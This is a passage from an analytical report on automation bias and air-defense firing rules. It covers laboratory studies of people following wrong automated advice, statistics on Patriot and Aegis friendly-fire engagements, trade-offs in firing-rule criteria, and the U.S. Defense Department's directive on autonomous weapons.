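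Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they had no good reason to follow an instruction that the gauges contradicted.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
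| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 in the last column was calculated by subtraction from the totals. It is unsurprising because students without the aid had no wrong prompts to follow. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong prompts.

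Students without the aid did better only on the events where the aid failed, although the published abstract emphasizes that result. Over the whole session, the aided students handled five more events correctly: they gained 11 on ordinary events and lost about six when the aid failed. Whether the aid was worth using depends on how much harm each error does. By these figures, if following a wrong prompt did more than 2.3 times as much harm as missing an event, the students would have been better off without the aid. The harm from firing on a friendly aircraft could easily pass that threshold in peacetime, but perhaps not during a missile attack on a city.

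In a follow-up study, Skitka tested whether people who obey a wrong prompt, the second kind of mistake in the table, fail to look at the gauges or look and discount them. She had 70 students imagine piloting an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing, and told them how reliable each source was. The students generally followed the more reliable source and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. The danger of shutting down the wrong engine made no difference. She concluded that people who obey wrong prompts mostly fail to look at the gauges.

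This null result is useful, but the students had no other task and the conflicting evidence was written out in front of them. Mosier, Skitka and Heers complicated the explanation when they found that professional pilots in a simulator tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If an operator can sincerely recall confirming evidence that never appeared, an operator's statement after an accident that the crew checked the track does not prove that it did. The sailor on the Vincennes who called out a falling altitude may have made a similar mistake without any prompting from the computer.

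### Tasks closer to air defense

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, had people identify aircraft in a simulated air defense task. Some got information about the aircraft's status, some got a recommendation, and some got both. All three aids helped when they were correct. When the aid was wrong, performance dropped least among people who had only status information.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), eighteen participants matched friendly weapons to enemy targets using an automated aid that either organized the relevant information or recommended a choice. When the aid was right 80 percent of the time, its failures harmed decisions more if it recommended choices than if it organized information. When it was right only 60 percent of the time, failures of either kind of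 aid harmed decisions.

The likely reason is that a person must interpret status information before acting on it, and may notice a problem while doing so, whereas a recommendation only has to be accepted. But this distinction is hard to apply to Patriot. The missile symbol on the Tornado's track was formally only a description, but the rules of engagement let the crew fire on the basis of that symbol, so it was nearly a recommendation to fire.

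The largest experiment of this kind also used aircraft identification. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They usually then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was wrong about half the time. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23 percent of cases.

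That figure includes changes for the better, so it is not an error rate. The participants were also poor at the task. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, against the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a trained identifier would do.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to a group more like future operators, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent, apparently counting trials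 in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjustment for other differences, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against 52 percent for the public, but the gap remains after adjusting for practice scores. This adjustment cannot separate the effect of a West Point education from differences in who attends, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that soldiers are especially prone to accept a machine's advice.

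### Confidence, time and difficulty

Information about an aid's reliability can help people decide when to use it. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) simulated an aid that sends a soldier's target a coded query and shows "friend" or "unknown." As with aircraft IFF, "unknown" did not prove the target was an enemy. Participants relied on the "unknown" signal more appropriately when the researchers told them how often it was right.

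Disclosure does not always have this effect. Justin Hollands, a Canadian defense researcher who worked on that study, later tested an aid that detects targets for soldiers. He told Motherboard, in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot?*, that participants who knew which way the aid was biased were more likely to identify targets in line with its bias. It is unclear from his remark whether they were using the information sensibly or simply conforming to the aid.

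General assurances about a system's reliability are riskier than measured error rates. In the West Point experiment, the researchers told cadets that some advisers had undergone "extensive testing and training" and that others were still being tested. Whether the advice was correct was randomized, so the "tested" advisers were no better than the others. Cadets still changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases after advice from the "tested" advisers, compared with 4.6 percent after advice from the others. Kahn and colleagues interpret this difference as well-calibrated trust, and the cadets had no reason to doubt the description, but the description alone produced the difference. The Army had likewise taught Patriot crews to trust software with known faults.

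In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, harder rounds gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft. When the advice came from AI, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in these rounds. Because both conditions changed at once, the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. It is also consistent with a sensible strategy, since advice is more useful to someone who could not see the aircraft properly.

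People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their probability of doing so was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent among those with the least background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to think they understand a subject but not enough to see its difficulties. The differences are small. The survey also measured general background, such as having used AI products or written code, whereas Patriot operators needed to know the weaknesses of one particular system.

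A long run of good performance can worsen automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software may therefore make fewer wrong classifications, but each one may be harder for the crew to catch.

### Training, a second operator and accountability

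Skitka also used the flight task to test remedies, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's prompts and a second that they must. A third group received an explanation of automation bias and how to avoid both errors. Out of six wrong prompts, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the explanation produced a statistically reliable improvement, and students who received it still followed 43 percent of the wrong prompts. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt had no effect.

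None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid did not announce them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the published version of the study. The difference makes sense, because a wrong prompt gives a trained person a reason to check. When the aid shows nothing, people can catch an event only if they keep watching everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to save them.

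More surprisingly, pairs of students did no better than students working alone. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. The second student also had arithmetic problems to do, which may explain part of the result, but operators in a real crew have other work too. The experiment gives little reason to count the two operators in a Patriot van as two independent checks.

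The evidence that holding people responsible reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots in their simulator that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only afterward, and careful pilots may simply be more likely both to check and to feel responsible. Similarly, Skitka's students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong prompts. These results suggest that a sense of responsibility matters, but they give little reason to think that the threat of punishment instills it. The Army board that recommended a reprimand after White's death may have had other reasons, but the reprimand was unlikely to make future crews check better.

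### People who ignore a good aid

Distrust of automation can do just as much harm. Hollands told Motherboard that participants detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased. A soldier who switched it off because it was imperfect would have missed more targets. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) reports a similar benefit for air traffic controllers, who detected conflicts between aircraft sooner and more accurately with reliable automation than by hand. When the automation was imperfect, their performance fell significantly, and they felt more confident about working without it.

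Kahn and colleagues report much more distrust, with both cadets and the public rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. The true rate was probably far lower. Under the survey's design, the cadets should have received AI advice about 524 times in the easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516 trials. It therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right at first and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

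The same paper presents the Vincennes as a case of distrust, in which Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry does not support that description. Sailors, not the computer, assigned the airliner's identity, and most of them relied on each other's reports without looking at the computer's data.

### From the laboratory to a Patriot van

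The experiments apply much better to some Patriot engagements than to others. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, and the West Point cadets had a picture of the aircraft, so those who followed wrong advice were neglecting evidence in front of them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no comparable evidence. Unbiased people with the same information might also have accepted the system's classification, so the experiments do not show that the crew's acceptance of it was biased.

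The shootdown of White's F/A-18 is a closer match, because Echo's crew had detailed track data that nobody checked before the launch. That fits Skitka's conclusion that people follow wrong prompts because they do not check the available data. Alpha's officers did check and held their fire, but they also had more time.

Training to trust the system is a separate cause of accepting its mistakes. The students and survey participants had no orders to believe the aid, and the students had explicit warnings that it could be wrong. When procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues blame senior officers' decisions, not the operator's psychology. A crew that obeys such a procedure will accept wrong classifications whether or not its members are prone to automation bias. The experiments may therefore understate how often Patriot crews would have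 accepted a mistake.

The order of events also suggests that Patriot operators were more likely to accept the computer's answer than people in the aircraft surveys were. Those people gave an answer before they received any advice, and many people dislike changing an answer. A Patriot operator usually saw the computer's classification before forming a judgment. Students could avoid an error by ignoring a wrong prompt, but an operator in automatic mode has to intervene, because ignoring a wrong classification allows the launch. None of these experiments tested whether people will stop a wrong action that is already under way.

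How often the aid fails also matters. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in a little over an hour, so students had plenty of chances to learn that it was unreliable, and they estimated its accuracy at about 82 percent when it was 94. Patriot crews may watch for weeks without a dangerous misclassification, which should make the first one harder to catch. The crews in Kuwait in 2003 were an exception. Like the students, they had seen their system make mistakes, in their case false missile tracks, but they had no reliable way to tell which tracks were false.

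The difference between students and professionals does not seem to be the main obstacle to applying these results, since airline pilots and air traffic controllers also made errors with imperfect automation. Experience can still help. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, instead of losing trust in the whole group when one performed badly. But those pilots could compare several machines, while a Patriot crew had only one computer.

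A more direct test would put trained Patriot crews in a simulator, include friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabeled as missiles, and compare crews who had an independent air picture with crews who did not. It would also have to vary what the crews had learned about the system's faults. The Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software came closer to this than any of the laboratory studies, but it had no comparison group.

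## How often the rules led to wrongful engagements

The best public evidence of how often an air defense system gives wrong advice during a war comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because the U.S. military released both the number of Patriot engagements and the number of friendly flights. Experiments can't measure this rate, though they can measure how often people accept a machine's wrong advice. Patriot's critics and defenders have drawn opposite conclusions from the Iraq record because they divide the same two shootdowns of friendly aircraft by different totals.

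### Eleven engagements and 41,000 sorties

Hawley reported in 2007 that American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements were wrongful. Hawley writes that this rate prompted General Vane to ask for a study of Patriot's operators.

With only 11 engagements, the exact 95 percent interval for the true share that were wrongful is wide, running from about 2.3 percent to 52 percent. At the lower limit, two or more wrongful engagements would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and at the upper limit, two or fewer would be just as rare. The calculation assumes that every engagement had the same chance of being wrong, which is doubtful because commanders changed their procedures after the first shootdown.

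Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board called this a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of 1 in 20,500, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 169,000.

In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an officer named Green, who had led a Patriot task force in Israel, defended the system by measuring its errors against the number of sorties flown. He counted more than 15,800 sorties over Iraq by mid-April and put the success rate at 99.8 percent. By his sortie count, the rate was higher, since two losses in 15,800 sorties leave 99.99 percent of flights unharmed. A rate of 99.8 percent would mean that Patriot had shot at about 32 aircraft.

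The 18 percent and the 1 in 20,500 describe the same record but answer different questions. A pilot wants to know the risk of each flight. A crew about to fire wants to know how likely it is that the target is friendly, and that depends on how many real missiles the enemy launches:

wrongful share = (F × r) / (F × r + M)

The wrongful share of engagements depends on how many real missiles a system engages, as well as how often it engages friendly aircraft. In 2003, Patriot made 2 wrongful engagements and engaged 9 real missiles, so the wrongful share was 2 in 11, or about 18 percent. If it had engaged 900 missiles amid the same friendly traffic, with the same chance of a wrongful engagement per friendly sortie, the share would have been 2 in 902, or about 0.2 percent. The share would have been about 80 times lower even though Patriot was no better at recognizing friendly aircraft.

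Two wrongful shots per campaign is still a lot. If a commander will accept an average of only one in every ten campaigns of 41,000 sorties, the rate would have to fall to 1 in 410,000 sorties, a twentieth of the 2003 rate.

| Real missiles engaged | Wrongful share at 1 in 20,500 | Wrongful share at 1 in 410,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18% | 1.1% |
| 90 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 900 | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Proving that a system had reached the lower rate would be very hard. Even at the 2003 rate, about one campaign in seven would pass without a wrongful shot by chance. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 410,000 sorties, the coalition would need to fly about 1.2 million sorties without a wrongful shot, about as many as in 30 wars like the one in 2003.

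The table also assumes that r stays the same in a heavier attack. More missiles might lead crews to switch to automatic mode, which would raise r, or lead commanders to keep friendly aircraft away, which would lower r.

### Separate rates for each classification

The 11 engagements came from two Patriot classifications with very different records. The ballistic missile classification led to ten engagements, one of which was wrong. The anti-radiation missile classification led to only one, the wrongful engagement of the Tornado.

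| Classification | Engagements | Wrongful | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |

A single engagement cannot show that one rule was less accurate than the other. The stronger argument against the anti-radiation rule is that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems, so there were almost no targets the rule could correctly identify. If the enemy never launches such missiles, nearly every engagement under the rule will be wrong, even if it misidentifies only one friendly flight in a million. Whether to leave such a rule on therefore depends as much on intelligence about the enemy as on the rule's accuracy.

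The same logic applied to all aircraft over Iraq. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, said in *Patriot-Plane Postmortem* (2003) that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British."

The total also depends on what counts as an engagement. Hawley's 11 engagements involved nine missiles and two aircraft, so they exclude the launch at a "spurious track" that the air battle log recorded shortly before the Tornado's loss. Adding it would make three wrongful engagements out of 12, or 25 percent. Hawley's count may also leave out other engagements. The Defense Science Board's task force heard a briefing on "Patriot Volleys 2-15," which implies at least 15 volleys, though some may have been repeat shots at one target or shots by allied batteries.

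Public sources also disagree about how many missiles Patriot had the chance to engage. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information wrote in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) that the Army's history documented 23 Iraqi launches. The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, but the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why several others went unengaged. The share of engagements that were wrongful does not count missiles that went unengaged, so a crew could bring it down to zero by never firing.

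### What a sortie count leaves out

Sorties are an imperfect denominator because several batteries may observe one aircraft, and each can misclassify it separately. The Board counted about 60 Patriot fire units and put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions." If all 60 had observed every flight, there would have been 2.5 million observations and one wrongful engagement for every 1.2 million. The true number of observations was lower, since many flights never came near most of the batteries. The number of batteries is also uncertain. The Board gives up to 62, while *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives 54.

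Most aircraft never look like a missile. The Tornado was at risk because it was descending toward a battery and not answering IFF queries. If 40 of the 41,000 flights had done the same (an invented figure), the rate for those flights would be 1 in 40, and the rate for the rest might be close to zero. The average of 1 in 20,500 would then be a poor estimate of the risk to a pilot with a working transponder on a route far from any battery.

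Sorties may be the wrong unit for measuring how often errors like the one involving White's F/A-18 occur. If interference between Patriot radars created the false missile track, the number of mistakes would depend heavily on how close together the batteries were and how long they were transmitting. Doubling the flights would not double the false tracks, but it would make an interceptor fired at one more likely to home in on a friendly jet.

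The Air Force also withdrew the batteries' authority to fire during the 30 days, after White died about two weeks into the war. If it did so promptly and about half the sorties had been flown by then, the rate while batteries were free to fire was closer to 1 in 10,000.

### Missiles fired in the Red Sea

U.S. Navy ships began shooting down Houthi missiles and drones in late 2023, and in January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, commander of Naval Surface Forces, released a tally for the first 15 months. According to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*, the ships had fired 380 munitions, made up of 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 rounds from five-inch guns. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) gives the same counts but says the munitions were fired in "380 separate engagements," which can be right only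 if every target received exactly one missile or one shell.

The share of engagements that were wrongful depends on what counts as an engagement. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired two SM-2s at two friendly jets. If the tally of 380 engagements includes these two, they make up 0.5 percent of it. If only missiles count, the share is 0.9 percent if ships fired one at each target and 1.8 percent if they fired an average of two.

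All three figures are far below Patriot's 18 percent in 2003, but they do not show that Aegis crews are better at recognizing friendly aircraft. The ships faced many more real threats than the Patriot batteries did, which alone lowers the share. McLane broke the tally down by munition, not by firing mode. The Gettysburg's captain decided to fire at the jets, but it is unknown how many of the other shots a person approved.

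### Counts from the Gulf and Ukraine

The largest published count comes from the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Cooper (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the Senate that U.S. forces flew more than 10,200 sorties in 38 days of major combat. In the same operation, American and partner defenses intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. U.S. forces therefore flew about seven sorties for each ballistic missile intercepted, compared with more than 4,000 coalition sorties per missile in 2003.

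At the 2003 rate, 10,200 sorties would produce an expected 0.5 wrongful Patriot engagements, with a 61 percent chance of none. A campaign with no Patriot fratricide would therefore be weak evidence that Patriot had improved. Even if nothing had changed since 2003, the expected number of wrongful engagements would be only about 0.03 percent of the number of ballistic missile engagements.

Cooper's total covers several countries and many kinds of weapons, and does not separate automatic from human-approved fire. The U.S. Army accounted for more than 1,200 of the missiles and drones, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*. It had also engaged 125 ballistic missiles in the 12-day war of June 2025. Central Command declined to give TWZ the Navy's and Air Force's numbers. These figures all count successes against enemy weapons, so they would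 not include a shot at a friendly aircraft.

Patriot's part is smaller still, because the United States and the Gulf states generally do not use it against drones, as CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains. TWZ cites a CSIS estimate that the American stock of Patriot interceptors fell from about 2,300 to 1,030 between the start of the war and the April ceasefire. If crews fired all of the roughly 1,270 missing interceptors, at two per target, they engaged about 635 targets, almost 60 times as many as in 2003. But the United States has also refilled its partners' stocks, so some may have gone to allies instead.

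The Gulf states' figures have a similar problem. Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates had "dealt with" 414 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,914 drones by 29 March. CSIS found that the Emirates stopped publishing interception counts on 9 March and has since published only detections, so the total may include weapons that nobody shot at. CSIS also could not tell whether the Gulf states' figures included American interceptions.

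Wrongful engagements are just as hard to attribute to firing rules. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts at least four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire, three of them to Kuwaiti air defenses. But AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down those three while responding to Iranian drones. The fourth, an F-16, went down on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft," according to a Central Command statement quoted by Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. If both accounts are correct, none of the four losses can be attributed to a ship's or ground battery's firing rules. Dividing four by the number of missiles intercepted would therefore not give a clear error rate for those rules.

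CSIS gives interception rates for Ukraine, the highest of which match the 80 to 90 percent that some Gulf states report. These rates measure the share of Russian weapons that the defenses stopped and don't count friendly aircraft hit. In August 2024 Ukraine was investigating whether a Patriot had shot down one of its own F-16s, according to a headline listed in DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in “Friendly Fire”* (2026). Even if confirmed, this case would not yield a rate without the number of Patriot engagements or friendly flights. It would help compare modes only if Ukraine also disclosed which mode the battery was in.

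### Comparing automatic and human-approved fire

A fair comparison needs the mode of every engagement, and even the small record from 2003 lacks it. The shot at White's F/A-18 was automatic, and a human probably approved the one at the Tornado. The modes of the other nine engagements are not public, and the comparison depends entirely on them:

| If the nine ballistic missile engagements were ... | Automatic fire: wrongful | Human-approved fire: wrongful |
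|---|---|---|
| all automatic | 1 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| all human-approved | 1 of 1 | 1 of 10 |

The top row is probably closer to the truth, since Hawley mentions batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Even so, it would not show that automatic fire was safer, because automatic mode would have been used against a threat Iraq was using, while people handled one that Iraq never used against ground systems.

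It is hard to judge how well people supervise the rules because some near misses go unreported. Public accounts of 2003 describe two friendly jets that Patriot displayed as missiles but crews did not shoot. With the two aircraft shot down, that makes four known mistakes, and crews caught half of them. If they also caught another 96 that went unreported, they caught 98 percent. The Gettysburg's targeting of a third friendly aircraft, which Air Force Times described a year later, became public through the Navy's investigation of the shots at the other two.

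Exercises had revealed some of these mistakes before the March 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Joint Forces Command spokesperson told the Arms Control Association that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions" in a March 2000 evaluation, and that an April 2002 exercise had produced more simulated engagements of friendly forces. These reports cannot be used to calculate a rate of wrongful engagements without the number of friendly flights in each exercise.

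The classified reports may contain better figures for 2003, since the Defense Science Board's task force heard a briefing on the data available for assessing Patriot's performance against missiles and in the friendly fire incidents. To compare the modes, an analyst would need a record of every friendly track that met a firing rule, including the mode at the time, how long the crew had to act, and whether anyone stopped the shot.

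## What a firing rule can express, and who remains responsible

Even a complete record of engagements would not show whether a firing rule fairly translated the orders behind it. Those orders tell people to respond to a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack), and to spare civilians and others whom the law of war protects. A rule can test only track data, so the people who write it need measurements to represent these terms, and some terms can be represented much better than others.

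### Measurements that stand in for legal terms

A ballistic missile is the easiest target to describe in a firing rule. Once its engine burns out, it moves almost entirely under gravity, so its speed and height follow from its range. Ignoring air resistance, a missile launched at 45 degrees with a range of R meters needs a speed of √(g × R), where g is 9.81 m/s², and climbs to a height of R/4. For a range of 150 km, that is about 1,210 m/s and 37.5 km. Airliners cruise at about 11 km, and fighters rarely fly above 20 km, so a rule that requires a track to have passed above 25 km excludes nearly every aircraft.

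The path is also good evidence of a hostile act. A computer that has followed part of the curve can calculate the rest, including the point of impact. If the missile is falling toward a defended town, the attack has already begun, and the missile has no crew who could turn back or prove to be friendly. But the path is evidence only if the track is real, and the false or contaminated track that led to White's death also had a launch point and an impact point.

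A descending aircraft with a failed transponder is much harder to classify because radar cannot measure the pilot's purpose. Pilots descend to land as well as to attack, a missing friendly reply is weak evidence of an enemy, and an aircraft heading toward the battery may be heading for the runway beside it. A friendly pilot returning with a failed transponder shows all three signs for innocent reasons, so together they are weaker evidence of an attack than they seem.

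| What the orders refer to | Measurable stand-in | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile attack on a defended place | Predicted point of impact | Well, if the track is real |
| Attack by a sea-skimming missile | Low, fast and closing | Well, where few friendly aircraft fly low |
| An aircraft's hostile intent | Closing, descending, no friendly reply | Badly |
| A civilian airliner | Civil IFF reply, airway, height | Fairly well, but an enemy can imitate all three |
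| A pilot trying to surrender | None in ordinary track data | Not at all |

People cannot observe intent either, and the crew of the Vincennes inferred it wrongly. But people can consider evidence that a rule leaves out because its writers did not anticipate it, as the two sailors on the Sides did when they thought the same track might be a pilgrim flight.

When a rule can't express a judgment, people can make the judgment themselves and enter the result as data. If a rule permits fire only on tracks an operator has labeled hostile, the decision to fire can reflect anything the operator knows. It also reflects the operator's mistakes, and the labeling takes up some of the time that automatic fire was meant to save.

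### Broad and narrow criteria

Suppose a rule classifies a fast track as an anti-radiation missile if it descends more steeply than a set limit. In one month, the enemy fires 20 of these missiles at a battery, and friendly aircraft make 1,000 approaches to a nearby base. These figures are invented.

| Minimum descent angle | Missiles missed, of 20 | Friendly aircraft matched, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
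| 3 degrees | 0 | 40 |
| 10 degrees | 2 | 4 |
| 20 degrees | 8 | 0 |

If the system fires on every match, raising the limit from 3 to 10 degrees spares 36 friendly aircraft and lets two missiles through. This is worthwhile unless a missed missile does more than 18 times as much harm as a shot at a friendly aircraft. Raising the limit again, to 20 degrees, spares four more aircraft but lets six more missiles through, which is worthwhile only if a missed missile does less than two-thirds as much harm as a shot at a friendly aircraft.

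The answer also depends on the enemy. If the enemy fires 200 missiles instead of 20, the change from 3 to 10 degrees lets 20 of them through, and the break-even figure falls from 18 to 1.8. If the enemy has no such missiles, the best choice is to switch the rule off. Engineers can estimate how many aircraft and missiles each limit would match, but a commander has to weigh the harms and judge what the enemy has. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles fixed the answer in advance for every theater, and the British board found them too broad for Iraq.

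Broad criteria do much less harm if a match only alerts a crew that can tell missiles from friendly aircraft. Suppose the crew wrongly rejects one missile and fires on two of the 40 friendly aircraft. It then makes fewer errors of each kind than automatic fire with the 10-degree limit.

### Place, time and the person who activates the rule

A commander can also keep the same criteria but restrict when they apply. Suppose the battery activates the 3-degree rule for one hour a day, when intelligence or a launch warning suggests an attack. If friendly approaches are spread evenly over the day, fewer than two friendly aircraft a month match the rule, down from 40. If the warnings cover 18 of the 20 missiles, the rule misses two. The 10-degree limit misses the same number, but the restricted rule puts less than half as many friendly aircraft at risk. The improvement comes entirely from the intelligence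 and launch warnings, which the battery's radar does not provide.

In practice, friendly flights bunch. Aircraft often return from a raid at about the time the enemy retaliates, as they did when the Gettysburg fired on two jets. If traffic in the active hour were six times the average, about ten friendly aircraft would match the rule, and the 10-degree limit would again be safer. To keep the advantage, someone would have to hold the returning aircraft elsewhere or bring them in through a sector where the rule was off.

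These choices can matter more than the software. Wood, Robbins and colleagues observe in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use are usually far more important.

The person who activates a rule is predicting that traffic over the next minutes or hours will resemble the traffic the rule was written for, and has to notice when that stops being true. An alarm gives a crew a clear reason to switch a rule on, but there is often no comparable signal to switch it off, so a rule can stay active after the reason for it has passed.

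### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets limits of this kind for the U.S. military. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain more input from the operator. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area was new. He takes the requirement to mean that the department cannot field weapons unbounded in time and geography.

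The department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, even if an operator can override it. This definition covers Aegis in Auto-Special, Patriot in automatic mode and Phalanx. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase the directive does not define. An autonomous weapon normally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. But the department exempts from this approval operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks." Defending against such attacks is the main purpose of the firing rules in Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot. Exempt systems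 still need realistic testing, a legal review and trained operators. Their displays must also make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. If Hawley is right about the order to ready the launchers on 2 April 2003, the battalion's tactical director had lost track of this distinction.

The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. Scharre includes aircraft among them, so the exemption treats a jet with a pilot the same as a missile, even though the Joint Chiefs normally keep decisions about aircraft at a higher level than decisions about ballistic missiles. The exemption also depends on a system's intended use. If a computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile, the crew is still using the system for its exempt purpose.

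A more basic difficulty is that the exemption depends on supervision where supervision is weakest. The department's definition requires that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," but a Phalanx operator has a few seconds against a fast missile. The department could reply that operators supervise the whole attack as well as each shot. An operator who sees a gun fire at chaff can indeed prevent the next burst, though only after the first mistake.

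The directive accepts a trade-off between broad and narrow criteria. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." The department adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing, but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. An engagement is unintended if commanders or operators did not mean to attack that target, so a system can follow its rule exactly and still carry out an unintended engagement, as Patriot did when it shot down the Tornado.

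In 2023 the department also widened the exemption. Supervised weapons no longer have to be in the same place as the people they defend, so there may be nobody close enough to shut down a malfunctioning one by hand. Scharre reads the directive as letting the military put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval and without meeting the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. This is hard to justify with the usual argument for automatic fire, because the vessel has no crew for a slower decision to endanger. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons, and objected that it kept the structure and substance of the old one.

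On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new text. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system whose crew had a veto would meet that definition even if the crew had no time to use it. Senator Ruben Gallego warned the Pentagon in a letter against a revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force, according to his office.

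Congress may set firmer requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law in June that would require human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could provide the count of caught mistakes that is missing from the public record. The Pentagon's operational testing office would do much of the checking, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

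### Has human control become a formality?

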